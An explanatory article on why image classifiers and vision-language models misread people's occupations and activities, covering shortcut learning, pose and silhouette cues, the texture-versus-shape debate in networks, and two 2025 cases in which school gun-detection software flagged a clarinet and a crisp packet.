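# How image models misread occupations and activities: pose, silhouette, context and shortcut learning

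## How an image model assigns an occupation or activity to a person

Occupation and activity recognition is a branch of computer vision in which software names what a person in an image is doing ("running", "hailing a taxi") or does for a living ("chef", "traffic officer"). Developers want it for sorting photo collections, describing pictures to blind people and helping driverless cars interpret pedestrians. An image model, a program that takes in an image and returns a label or some text, has only the pixels and its training to go on. During training, it learns which visible features tend to accompany each label. These features are called *cues* and include postures, clothing, objects and backgrounds. The model makes mistakes when the cues in an image fit a different label better than the correct one.

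A person photographed with one arm raised above the head could be conducting an orchestra, holding back traffic at a junction or trying to get a taxi. The arm looks much the same in each case, so other details have to distinguish them. A baton and rows of seated players point to a conductor, a reflective vest and a line of halted cars point to a traffic officer, and a suitcase on the kerb with a cab approaching points to a passenger. Cropping the picture tightly around the body and dressing each person in a dark coat would remove most of that evidence.

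Engineers working on driverless cars face the same ambiguity. In *Gesture Matters*, Mahdi, Rezaei and Merat (2026) collected the meanings that earlier studies had given to roadside gestures. A hand raised overhead was a request to stop or pull over, a gesture traffic police also use, while a hand raised only to head height meant thanks or a greeting. They then trained a classifier on 180 short videos, using only the coordinates of 17 points on the body. It was right 83% of the time using the points' positions alone, and 87% when hand movement was added. With positions alone, it had the most trouble with "Stop", which overlapped with "Thank & Greet", probably because the hand is in almost the same place in both. The coordinates contained no information about clothing or the street, so the classifier couldn't use either to tell the gestures apart.

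### From pixels to a label

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers for its red, green and blue. A classifier, the older kind of image model, passes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and sends them on in modified form. What comes out near the end is a list of numbers, *z*, that summarises the image. The final layer uses this list to give every label *k* a score, $s_k = w_k \cdot z + b_k$, where $w_k$ and $b_k$ are the weights for that label. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one:

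$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

If "conductor" scores 3, "traffic officer" 1 and "taxi passenger" 0, the shares are about 84%, 11% and 4%. These shares only compare the labels on the list with one another. Without "taxi passenger" on the list, the model will still label a photograph of a passenger as a conductor or an officer, possibly with a high share.

Training sets the weights. Engineers usually start from random values, run labelled images through the network and compute a penalty for each one, commonly $-\log p$, where $p$ is the share the network gives the correct label. The penalty is close to zero when $p$ is close to one. An algorithm adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, then repeats this over many images. The label is the only human knowledge about the picture that the penalty uses. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*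 (2024), a survey of how models come to rely on the wrong feature, illustrates this with the task of telling land birds from water birds, in which the model gets images and labels but no information about what defines either kind of bird. Similarly, a photograph labelled "conductor" comes with no information that the baton is relevant and the curtain isn't.

A vision-language model learns from images and text together. One widely used example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). One of CLIP's two networks turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length. The similarity of an image and a text is the cosine of the angle between their lists *u* and *v*, $u \cdot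 v / (\lVert u \rVert \lVert v \rVert)$. During training, the team took a batch of *N* = 32,768 image-text pairs, computed the similarity of all *N* × *N* combinations, and adjusted both networks to raise the similarity of the *N* true pairs and lower that of the rest.

To label a photograph, a user writes phrases such as "a photo of a conductor" and "a photo of a traffic officer", and the model picks the one with the highest similarity to the image. The user can add new labels without retraining the model, but the choice of phrases can change the answer a lot. In *CLIP*, the announcement that accompanied the model, OpenAI reported that when the options combined race labels with a few terms like "criminal" and "animal", CLIP put about 32.3% of images of people aged 20 or under into the offensive categories. Adding the option "child" reduced this to about 8.7%.

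Other vision-language models answer questions in sentences. Typically, a vision encoder much like CLIP's image network feeds a large language model through a connector, which converts image features into a form the language model can process. The question is also part of the input and can affect the output. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested several of these models for gender bias by asking, for example, whether a photo contained a female doctor. In one of them, InstructBLIP, the vision layers contributed almost nothing to the measured effect when the question named an occupation, but contributed the most when it didn't. The wording of a question can therefore change where in the model an error arises.

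Researchers also differ in how much uncertainty their prompts allow. In one prompt, *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* (2025) offers 32 labels, including "Criminal" but no "cannot tell" option, and requires a choice "despite the limited context". *DSO* (2025), a paper on reducing bias, uses a scenario of helping blind and low-vision users and asks which of several people in a photo most likely has a given job. It instructs the model to rely on clothing, tools and setting, but the instruction can't guarantee that the answer depends on them.

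### Kinds of cue, and kinds of label

Pose is the arrangement of a person's body and limbs. Like Mahdi and colleagues, researchers often record it as keypoints, the coordinates of body joints and facial points. A silhouette is the person's filled outline with all inner detail removed. It keeps a little more than pose does, since it preserves both a raised arm and the shape of a hat, but it loses the badge on the hat. Clothing adds colour, texture and cut. The *context* is everything that surrounds the person, including objects such as a baton or a stethoscope, the scene, such as a concert hall or a kitchen, and other people.

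The last and most sensitive kind of cue is social appearance, such as apparent gender, age, skin colour and hairstyle. A model can pick up these cues without anyone intending it, but some researchers have used them on purpose. In *Predicting Occupation from Images by Combining Face and Body Context Information*, Chu and Chiu (2017) argued that a single photograph of a face makes it feasible to predict occupation, because faces carry information about age, gender and other things related to occupation. One of their two collections held 2,062 images of doctors, anchorpersons, athletes, policemen and professors from the websites of Asian organisations. They limited it to East Asian people so that ethnic variation would not interfere. Adding the body to the face improved the predictions.

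These categories overlap. A helmet is clothing, but it also changes the silhouette. A baton is context by the definition above, but it remains when someone crops out the concert hall. Most models also don't separate the cues internally. *Expanded Parts Model for Semantic Description of Humans in Still Images* (2015) describes a method that works from the person's full appearance and leaves any separation of factors to the model. It doesn't estimate pose first, even though some of the actions and attributes it covers correlate with pose. This is a reasonable way to build a recogniser, but it means a correct label is no evidence of which cue produced it.

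The labels also fall into two kinds, activities and occupations. An activity is what a person is doing when the photo is taken, while an occupation is a social role that the person keeps even when doing nothing. An orchestral conductor is still a conductor while asleep on a train, and a teenager does not become one by imitating the gestures in front of a loudspeaker. Some activities, such as hailing a taxi, are common to people of every occupation.

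A study can easily ask about a person's activity but test for occupation, or the reverse. For *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026), researchers generated images of faceless figures in settings typical of 15 occupations, from firefighter to florist, and prompted models to "Describe what this person is doing". A reply such as "a nurse is checking a chart" would describe an activity and also assign an occupation, and each part could be right or wrong independently. The image, or the next second of video, normally shows whether the person is checking a chart. Evidence that the person is a nurse may be outside the image, in a personnel file for example, and some researchers hold that a photograph often can't show a person's job.

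### The raised arm as a shortcut

Suppose a training set contains 100 images of people with a raised arm, and 95 of them show conductors. A model could label those 95 correctly using the rule "raised arm, therefore conductor". If only 50 of another 100 raised-arm images show conductors, the same rule's accuracy falls from 95% to 50%.

A rule like this is a shortcut. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but don't carry over to harder conditions. In a toy example, they trained a simple network to tell stars from moons. The stars in the training images were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network easily classified new images with the same layout, but it did no better than random guessing once the experimenters broke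 the link between shape and position, because it had learned position rather than shape.

The usual test would have missed this. Engineers normally hold back some of the original images and measure accuracy on those. In the conductor example, about 95 in 100 of the held-back raised-arm images would also show conductors, so the arm rule would seem very accurate.

A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and a label that holds in the data but does not define the label. People often use the term interchangeably with "shortcut", but *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* treats the correlation as a property of the data and calls it a shortcut only when a model relies on it. A model trained on the same 100 images might have used the baton instead of the raised arm, and then the correlation would have done no harm. Researchers disagree about why training so often produces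 models that rely on the arm, with some blaming the data and others the learning process. Even a perfect correlation can be spurious, because a raised arm would not be what makes someone a conductor even if all 100 training images had shown conductors.

Whether a cue is spurious depends on the task. If the label is "raising an arm", the raised arm defines it, and the concert hall is a spurious cue. The distinction between activities and occupations matters because the same posture, in the same photograph, can be the right evidence for an activity label and a shortcut for an occupation label.

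### The first occupation recognisers

Early systems for recognising occupations are easier to analyse than modern networks because their designers chose the cues by hand. One of the earliest, described in *Predicting Occupation via Human Clothing and Contexts* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2011), located four points on the upper body, at the hat, the torso and each shoulder, and cut out image patches around them. It then represented each patch as a combination of a few learned patterns, which captured details such as clothing type and haircut. Where the surroundings were visible, the system added features from the background. The dataset contained more than 5,000 images across 20 occupations, and the team concluded that occupation was "reasonably predictable" from clothing, with context as a supplement. The method assumed that each image showed one person roughly facing the camera.

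Shao, Li and Fu, in *What Do You Do?* (2013), set out to drop that assumption and to handle several people at once. They gathered over 7,000 images of 14 occupations by typing job names and related words into search engines and social networks. They chose the 14 from more than 200 occupations listed on Wikipedia, mainly by whether a human could recognise the job by eye, typically from a hat or uniform.

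Their system first detected body parts and cut out clothing patches, then shifted each patch a little up, down, left and right, so that a tilted or twisted body would not spoil the match. From the patches it estimated the probability of attributes such as "helmet", "apron", "striped" or "tight". Each person *i* thus became a list of attribute probabilities, $z_i$, which also included background features. To label everyone in the photo together, the system looked for the set of occupations $y$ with the highest total score:

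$$J = \sum_{i,j} w_{y_i,y_j}^{\top}\, l_{ij} + \sum_i w_{y_i}^{\top} z_i$$

The right-hand sum measures how well each person's attributes fit the proposed occupation. The left-hand sum measures how well the occupations fit each other, given people's relative positions. The term $l_{ij}$ records whether person *i* is above, below, overlapping, next to, near or far from person *j*. A standing figure beside a seated one raises the score for a waiter with a customer. The program labelled the clearest person first, then added the others one at a time, each with the label that raised the total most. The extra label "customer", which is not an occupation, was for people interacting with a waiter or a doctor.

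Shao and colleagues reported average precision. For each occupation, the system ranks all test images by score, and average precision is high when the true examples come near the top. A perfect ranking gets 100%, and a random one would get roughly 7% if the 15 labels were equally common. This differs from accuracy, which is the share of photos given the right label. The researchers also ran the 2011 method on their own images for comparison.

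| Average precision (%) | Background features | Method of Song and colleagues | New method, each person alone | New method, everyone jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier | 31.5 | 60.1 | 70.4 | 75.1 |
| Lawyer | 31.7 | 59.1 | 58.9 | 59.4 |
| Waiter | 17.6 | 20.6 | 24.4 | 28.9 |
| Police officer | 9.1 | 18.4 | 18.7 | 24.1 |
| Teacher | 7.8 | 13.6 | 14.8 | 15.7 |
| Average over all labels | 15.4 | 35.0 | 38.1 | 41.1 |

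Clothing accounted for most of the system's accuracy, and other people in the photo added a few points. The team chose these jobs because clothing identifies them, so the result doesn't show that clothing identifies jobs in general. Even so, the system did poorly on teachers, who have no distinctive dress, and spread its predictions for them across the other occupations. It also tended to mistake construction workers for firefighters. The "background" input was the entire image, including the person, so the 31.7% for lawyers in that column may reflect suits as well as courtrooms.

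When each person was judged alone, the new method improved most on the older one for soccer players (from 48.2% to 59.3%) and soldiers, who appear in many different poses. It brought no gain for lawyers, who nearly always face the camera. Shao and colleagues attributed this pattern to the new method's tolerance of pose. They treated a lunging or crouching body as a disturbance that made the uniform harder to recognize, and they designed the shifted patches to cancel it out. The patches may not have cancelled it completely, because one feature they measured in each patch was the direction of its edges, which changes when a person raises an arm.

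## The view that pose and outline decide the label

Posture can be a cue to the label, although Shao and colleagues treated it as noise. Goalkeepers dive, violinists tuck in their chins and surgeons bend over tables, so the outline of a body often correlates with a label. On one view, this correlation is strong enough for a model to label people largely by pose and silhouette. Researchers usually check this with a *masking test*, in which they hide part of each photograph (here, everything except the body) and measure what a classifier can still predict.

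### What a classifier can get from a body

One thorough masking test is about perceived gender, not occupation. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2022), Meister, Zhao and colleagues looked for visible features that correlate with gender labels in two large photograph collections. One was COCO, a set of everyday scenes in which annotators traced the outlines of people and objects. The gender labels came from words like "man" and "woman" in the captions, so they reflect how caption writers perceived people and may not match how those people identify.

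The team made several versions of the photographs, each with different information removed, and trained and tested a separate classifier on each. They measured performance by AUC, which here is the chance that the classifier gives a random image labelled female a higher "female" score than a random image labelled male. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

| What the classifier received | AUC on COCO (%) |
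|---|---|
| Full photograph | 93.4 |
| Person in full detail on a black background | 92.7 |
| White silhouette on a black background | 74.8 |
| 17 keypoints | 64.8 |
| 17 keypoints, rescaled and centred | 58.0 |
| White rectangle covering the person, on black | 58.0 |
| Background, with the person's exact shape blacked out | 79.6 |
| Background, with a black rectangle over the person | 70.8 |
| A list of which of 80 kinds of object are present | 75.4 |
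| The photograph's average red, green and blue | 58.0 |

Blacking out the scene lowered the score by less than a point, because the person's appearance was still visible. Painting the person white, which removes the face, skin, fabric and all colour, lowered it by almost 18 points. A silhouette still shows long hair or a skirt. Reducing it to keypoints removes those too, and lowered the score by another 10 points.

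The keypoints still show how large the person is and where they are in the frame. To remove this information, the team resized every set of keypoints to the same area and centered it, which left only the arrangement of the limbs. AUC fell to 58.0%. The team also switched to a simpler kind of network for this step, which may explain some of this last drop.

The figures that the classifier rated most male were small and in action, such as playing a sport or jumping, while those it rated most female were larger and standing still. Part of this difference comes from the photographer's distance, since people labelled female filled 18% of the image on average and people labelled male 13%. A classifier given only a plain white rectangle, which shows size and position but no limbs, scored 58.0%.

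This is good evidence that outlines are informative, but much weaker evidence that pose, meaning the arrangement of the limbs, is. Pose was about as informative as the photograph's average colour. A list of ten randomly chosen kinds of object, marked present or absent, also scored 58.0%. The silhouette did far better, probably because it includes hair and clothing.

The 74.8% shows only that the cue is available in the photographs. A model trained to name occupations may or may not use it. A classifier trained only on silhouettes has nothing else to use, while the one trained on full photographs might have relied on faces and clothes and ignored posture completely. Meister and colleagues make the same reservation about other tasks in general. They also doubt that "gender" is the right name for what their classifiers predict, since the output might be closer to "gender of the people who usually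 appear in a running pose". Similarly, an occupation classifier's "athlete" label could really mean "small figure in mid-stride".

The same paper examines an adversarial method for hiding gender, in which one network deletes pixels so that another can no longer guess the label. Of the deleted pixels, 23.2% were on people and 76.8% were in the scene. Meister and colleagues take this as a sign that gender cues are spread widely through a photograph. However, people fill less than a fifth of the average image, so deleting pixels at random would also remove mostly background. The method still blacked out about a fifth of the background, so its deletions clearly weren't limited to bodies.

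### Activities from joints alone

Stronger evidence for pose comes from skeleton-based action recognition, where the classifier receives only the positions of joints. A depth camera, or a program that estimates pose from ordinary video, finds each joint in every frame, so a clip becomes a table of joint coordinates over time. Many systems treat the body as a graph, with joints as points and bones as the lines between them. Each layer of the network updates the numbers for a joint using those of neighbouring joints and nearby frames, and the last layer scores the possible activities. Developers like skeleton data because it takes little memory and leaves out faces.

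Recognising activities from pose alone works surprisingly well. NTU-60 is a standard collection of 56,880 clips in which volunteers perform 60 activities indoors. *Revisiting Skeleton-based Action Recognition* (2021) reports 94.1% accuracy on it from skeletons alone, where guessing would get under 2%. In *Quo Vadis, Skeleton Action Recognition?*, Gupta, Thatipelli and colleagues (2020) compared several systems on the larger, 120-activity NTU-120, and the best got between 86% and 88%. One of these systems recognised "put on jacket" 99% of the time because the arm movements are distinctive enough, even though the skeleton data doesn't show the jacket.

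These volunteers were following instructions, so their movements were tidy. Gupta and colleagues also extracted skeletons from YouTube clips of 152 activities, and accuracy fell to about 56% or 57%, still far above guessing. But they had first removed activities they thought a skeleton couldn't show. They dropped "peeling apples" because it depends on the object, and "walking through snow" because only the scene separates it from walking. Among the remaining activities, the best system did well on gym exercises (93% for "mountain climber") and badly on "digging" (17%) and "falling off chair" (12%). Pose estimates from ordinary video are often wrong, and falls from chairs vary widely.

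The mistakes on the indoor clips are more useful here than the averages, because they cluster. With 60 activities there are 1,770 possible pairs to confuse, yet *Revisiting Skeleton-based Action Recognition* traces over 27% of its errors to just five of them. Most of the activities that go wrong in this field involve small hand movements in front of the body. *Strengthening Skeletal Action Recognizers via Leveraging Temporal Patterns* (2022) lists, for a system before its improvements, some activities alongside the one each most resembled:

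| Activity | Accuracy (%) | Most similar activity |
|---|---|---|
| Playing with phone | 60.0 | Stapling book |
| Typing on a keyboard | 64.4 | Writing |
| Balling up paper | 65.7 | Folding paper |
| Opening a box | 66.4 | Folding paper |
| Making a phone call | 78.2 | Playing with phone |

Other systems make similar mistakes. The model in *An Attention Enhanced Graph Convolutional LSTM Network for Skeleton-Based Action Recognition* (2019) labelled 20% of "reading" clips as "writing", and 19% of "writing" clips as "typing on a keyboard". The classifier in *Action-Attending Graphic Neural Network* (2017) sometimes labelled drinking from a bottle as answering a phone, as both involve lifting a hand to the head. In a live trial for *Semantic Labeling of Human Action For Visually Impaired And Blind People Scene* (2022), each activity was performed ten times from different viewpoints. The system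 recognised toothbrushing six times, and when it was wrong, it labelled the activity as a phone call.

The obvious explanation is that the skeleton leaves out the toothbrush, the bottle and the keyboard. *Part-based Graph Convolutional Network for Action Recognition* (2018) gives this explanation for the desk activities, which every model it compared confused. Adding ordinary video tests the explanation directly, because it should help if the missing object is the problem. When *Revisiting Skeleton-based Action Recognition* combined the skeleton with video, performance on the five worst pairs improved a lot.

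But missing objects don't explain all the errors. The NTU skeletons mark only the thumb and the tip of the hand, so they also leave out finger movements. Gupta and colleagues found that "make ok sign" and "make victory sign", neither of which involves an object, were among the worst-recognised activities in NTU-120. Typing and writing differ in finger movements as well as in the object used, so a skeleton with full hands might separate them without showing the keyboard. In the live trial, the system recognised clapping, which also involves no object, in only two of ten attempts.

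A third group of confusions comes from the order of events. Putting on a shoe and taking one off involve the same posture and the same shoe. In *Constructing Stronger and Faster Baselines for Skeleton-based Action Recognition* (2021), a larger version of the network got much better at telling these two apart, but reading, writing, typing and playing with a phone stayed hard. This makes sense if the joint movements differ between the two shoe activities but hardly differ among the desk activities. A photograph is a single frame, so it would lose the shoe distinction too.

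Pose can be enough to identify an occupation when the label more or less describes a movement, as "weightlifter" does. It does little to distinguish lawyers, accountants and teachers, who all spend time reading, writing and typing at desks.

### The objection from texture

The main objection is that networks seem bad at using outlines, even when outlines are informative. It comes from experiments on convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the standard design for image classifiers in the 2010s. A CNN slides small filters across the image, so its early layers respond to small patches and only later layers combine distant ones. Many researchers assumed that these later layers assembled the patches into whole shapes.

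To check, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used a *swap test*, which combines a cue from one class with a cue from another to see which one the model follows. They made 1,280 images from 16 categories by repainting pictures of objects and animals, each with the surface of a different category, such as a cat with elephant skin. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and picked a category. Four CNNs trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, labelled the same images.

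The researchers then counted the answers that matched the shape, $n_s$, and those that matched the texture, $n_t$, ignored all other answers, and computed the shape share:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

People scored 95.9%, while AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. People labelled the cat with elephant skin a cat, but ResNet-50 labelled it an Indian elephant. The networks also did much worse than people on plain black silhouettes.

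A likely reason is that classifying ImageNet photographs doesn't require shape. Geirhos and colleagues report that a modified CNN limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to contain an outline, still included the right label in its top five for 70% of ImageNet photographs. They also repainted the photographs in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category, and trained a ResNet-50 on them. Its shape bias was 81%, compared with 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on the original photographs, so the same design can learn to rely much more on shape.

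Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, found that networks trained on ordinary photographs become sensitive to small changes in shape. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tested VGG-19 on 40 black silhouettes. The right label was among its top five out of 1,000 for 20 of them, which is much better than chance. It was right on 13 of the 20 manufactured objects but only 7 of the 20 animals. When the researchers showed the same shapes in white on black, the total fell to 7.

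The researchers suspected that the network was using small pieces of the contour, such as the curve of a handle, rather than the whole shape. So they cut up six silhouettes that it had recognised and rearranged the parts. The right label stayed in the network's top five for five of them, and the network labelled the sixth, a shirt, as a "sweatshirt". People given unlimited time named only 37% of the scrambled shapes. The researchers also kept the overall shape but gave it a jagged, sawtooth edge. People had no difficulty recognising these images, but the network failed. Six images is a small sample, but both results support the researchers' suspicion.

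In 2022, Nicholas Baker and James Elder tried a subtler change. They cut silhouettes across the middle, flipped one half from left to right and rejoined the halves. They called the resulting shapes "Frankensteins". A Frankenstein bear has nearly all the contour of a normal bear, but its front legs are under its tail. In *MindSet*, a collection of vision tests for networks, Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2026) report that people usually become much worse at recognising images altered in this way, while networks' performance hardly changes.

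### How well the objection has held up

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that many of the swap test's repainted images are hard for both people and networks to recognise. The shape bias score doesn't show this because it depends only on the ratio of shape matches to texture matches. A model that matches the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as one that matches them in 80% and 20%. When the team let ordinary CNNs choose from all their labels instead of just the 16 categories, the networks matched the shape in only 4% of the images and the texture in 21%, too few for the resulting shape bias to be very informative.

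Kim's team built cleaner images that showed shape and texture in separate pictures, so each ability could be measured on its own. Ordinary CNNs named 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures. They did better on texture, but it's hard to describe a network that names nearly half of the shapes as blind to shape. The researchers chose categories that people find easy to identify by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, which probably raised the shape score.

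Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, degraded shape, texture or colour one at a time and measured how much performance fell. They found that CNNs depended mainly on local shape, and that newer designs and training methods reduced this dependence substantially. The title contradicts that of the 2018 paper, but the finding fits well with Baker's scrambled silhouettes. If it's right, older networks picked up pieces of contour but neglected how the pieces fit together, so their weakness was not with shape in general.

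That would also explain why training on repainted photographs helps less than it seems to. In *Does Resistance to Style-Transfer Equal Global Shape Bias?*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) asked models and people to pick the odd one out from an original image and two versions with the same local detail but a jumbled overall structure. An ordinary ResNet-50 succeeded 69.4% of the time and people 85.5%. The ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs, which performs much like people in the swap test, succeeded only 52.6% of the time. It had learned to disregard texture without learning to use the whole shape. One network, trained without labels to fill in hidden parts of images, did better than people, at 93.7%.

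For current models, the most relevant study is *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025). It used an image generator to make sets of 16 square tiles that form one animal in one arrangement and a different animal in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. Both pictures contain the same tiles, so no single tile can identify the animal. A model gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals, and with nine possible animals, guessing would succeed about once in 81 pairs.

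The team tested 86 models on 72 anagram pairs. ResNet-50 solved 16.67%. The SigLIP and EVA-CLIP families, trained on images with text roughly as CLIP was, included models that solved 77.78%, and the best models came close to human performance. Size and general accuracy don't explain the difference. A SigLIP model and a conventionally trained network of the same design had nearly equal accuracy on ImageNet, around 75%, but the conventional one solved only 23.61% of the anagrams. Both are *transformers*, which divide an image into patches and exchange information between all of them. When the researchers blocked exchanges between distant patches in another high-scoring transformer, its score collapsed, so it had been combining parts from across the image.

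However, Biscione and colleagues tested 15 networks, including transformers and recent CNNs, on images that can be recognised only by shape, such as line drawings reduced to dots. People get over 90% of these right, and no network came close. Both results can be true, because the anagrams look like paintings and the model has only nine animals to choose from, whereas a dotted line drawing looks like almost nothing in a typical training set. Current models can use whole shapes under favourable conditions, but they still depend more than people do on the image looking familiar.

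### From animals to people

None of the outline and texture experiments tested networks on naming a person's job or activity, so applying their results to people involves some guesswork.

Skin texture distinguishes an elephant from a cat, but not a conductor from a traffic officer. Occupations differ in the texture of clothing, such as a reflective vest, camouflage or a white coat. A network that depends on texture would therefore tend to follow clothing over pose, which fits the results of the early occupation recognisers. When the clothes are alike, texture can't separate the labels and the network has to learn another cue, so the objection is weakest in those cases.

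Baker and colleagues distinguish what a network does after ordinary training from what it can learn to do, and say that they tested only the first. Meister's silhouette classifier was a ResNet-50, the same design that relied on texture in the swap test, and it reached 74.8% after training on silhouettes. So a poor score on outlines doesn't mean that a network can't learn to use the outline of a body, because other cues may have worked better during its training.

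Baker's team suggested that networks may do worse on animal silhouettes because an animal's outline changes with its pose, which makes the outline an unreliable guide to the species. The same applies to occupations, since a nurse may sit, walk or reach for a shelf, but not to activities defined by posture. Pose should therefore matter more for activity labels than for occupation labels, though these experiments did not test this.

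The whole-shape tests are harder to apply to images of people. A person standing upright and facing the camera is nearly symmetrical, and Doshi and colleagues note that flipping half a silhouette does little to a symmetrical shape. Their anagrams also show only animals. Networks trained specifically on people may behave differently. *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* reports that face networks respond to how the features of a face are arranged, but it distinguishes this from sensitivity to an outline, so the finding provides little evidence about posture.

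A network that ignores the overall shape of the body could still mislabel a person because of part of the outline. That part might be a raised forearm, or a long straight edge at shoulder height, which could belong to a rifle or, as in one security alert, a clarinet. Baker's results with scrambled silhouettes suggest that one such part can be enough for a label even when the rest of the shape doesn't fit. To find out how much pose matters for occupations, researchers would need to vary pose, clothing and setting separately, for example by photographing a person with a conductor's posture and a traffic officer's clothes at a junction and again in a concert hall.

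## Security cameras that read a threat from posture

Many American schools run software that searches their security-camera footage for guns and alerts staff or police when it finds one. Developers usually train it on images such as pictures of people holding guns, according to The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025). Those pictures also show bent elbows, raised forearms and closed hands, so a detector could learn to treat a way of holding something as evidence of a gun. In late 2025, false alerts brought police to two schools, one where a student was holding a clarinet and another where a student was holding a crisp packet.

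### The clarinet

On 9 December 2025, software from the company ZeroEyes flagged an image from a camera at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. ZeroEyes employees, who review such images before the company sends an alert, passed it on. The school went into lockdown and police arrived within minutes. According to the police report, they were looking for a man in camouflage with a suspected weapon "in the position of a shouldered rifle". The report also mentioned a tactical vest, according to WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet*.

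An officer searched classrooms and found no gunman. Dispatchers then said that, on a closer look at the image, the rifle might be a band instrument. In the band room, where students were hiding, the officer found a boy with a clarinet. It was a Christmas-themed dress-up day, and he had come as a military character from the film *Red One*. He said he didn't know he was holding the clarinet in a way that would set off an alert, and police took no further action. The principal's letter to parents, which didn't mention the costume, described a student holding an instrument "as if it were a weapon" and asked families to discuss the dangers of pretending to have one.

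Sam Alaimo, a co-founder of ZeroEyes, told the Post, "We don't think we made an error, nor does the school." He said the image strongly resembled a gunman about to act, and that sending police was better than not sending them. The district's superintendent wrote to a parent, Kylee Ciullo, that the system had worked as intended. Ciullo defended the alert to WKMG, pointing out that the boy was in military dress and that a professional had considered a lockdown necessary.

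Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union doubts that having a professional confirm an alert adds much. He argued that if a computer reports a gun and seconds may matter, the person checking the image will lean towards calling it a weapon. Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network warned of "alarm fatigue", in which people stop taking alarms seriously, and of the danger when armed police arrive expecting a shooter. David Riedman, who founded a database of school shootings and worked briefly for ZeroEyes in 2023, called such systems "unproven technologies".

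Alaimo and his critics are partly arguing about different things. The label was wrong, because there was no weapon. Alaimo is defending a separate decision, to send police on a doubtful image, which depends on how likely a gun is and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### The crisp packet

On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, with teammates after football practice. He had a packet of Doritos, and software from the company Omnilert flagged him as possibly holding a gun.

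Baltimore County Public Schools later published a timeline in its *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). The alert went out at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two school safety officials and a police facilitator had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal, who hadn't seen the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23 in response to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

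In WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, Allen said officers pointed guns at him, made him kneel and handcuffed him. They found no weapon. Body-camera footage that police later released shows officers second-guessing the alert, WMAR reported in *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*. The police department maintained that its officers had "responded appropriately and proportionally" to the information they had, The Baltimore Banner reported. Omnilert told CNN that it regretted the incident and that its system is designed to pass possible threats to people for review, according to the copy of the article in the AI Incident Database.

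Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after several complaints. The office found that 15 people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department, The Baltimore Banner reported. The principal had opened it from a text message and enlarged the video. Investigators concluded that zooming in on a phone could cause someone to overlook the cancellation message. They couldn't confirm that principals had received in-person training before the system went live, because nobody supplied attendance logs. They recommended that the district reconsider how many people get alerts, use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year.

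The investigators also found no racial bias, reasoning that the software doesn't consider race or gender. Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that race played a part. Software can produce more false alarms for one racial group than another even without explicit information about race, so the direct test would be to compare those rates. Neither the Banner's nor WMAR's account of the findings mentions such a comparison. Davis also asked whether the principal would have called for help if the students had been white, which concerns the principal's decision rather than the detector.

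On 17 November 2026, Allen and three teammates sued Omnilert, Baltimore County, its school board and individual school and police officials. Their claims go further than the inspector general's findings, and no court has yet tested them. According to Simpson's (2026) summary of the complaint in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, police forced all four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. The students also allege that Omnilert had its own human reviewers, who missed the mistake and forwarded the alert before the district's staff saw it, according to *Omnilert*, a page about the case by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them.

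The students accuse Omnilert of negligence and the police of unlawful stops and searches. They also accuse school officials of using the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (quoted in Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools*). They want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using such detectors until they have adequate procedures for checking alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.

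### Which cue set off the alerts

There appears to be no published analysis of which pixels led the software to flag the clarinet. The police report and Alaimo both described how the boy was holding it, but these are people's descriptions of the image and don't show that the software responded to his posture. The image also contained a long, straight tube, camouflage and a tactical vest, which probably appear in many pictures of people with rifles.

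The software and the reviewers may have used different cues. WKMG describes ZeroEyes as scanning video for objects that look like weapons, so the software might have reacted mainly to the tube, and the reviewers to the stance and the uniform. In that case, the reviewers' agreement with the software would be weak evidence about which cues the software used.

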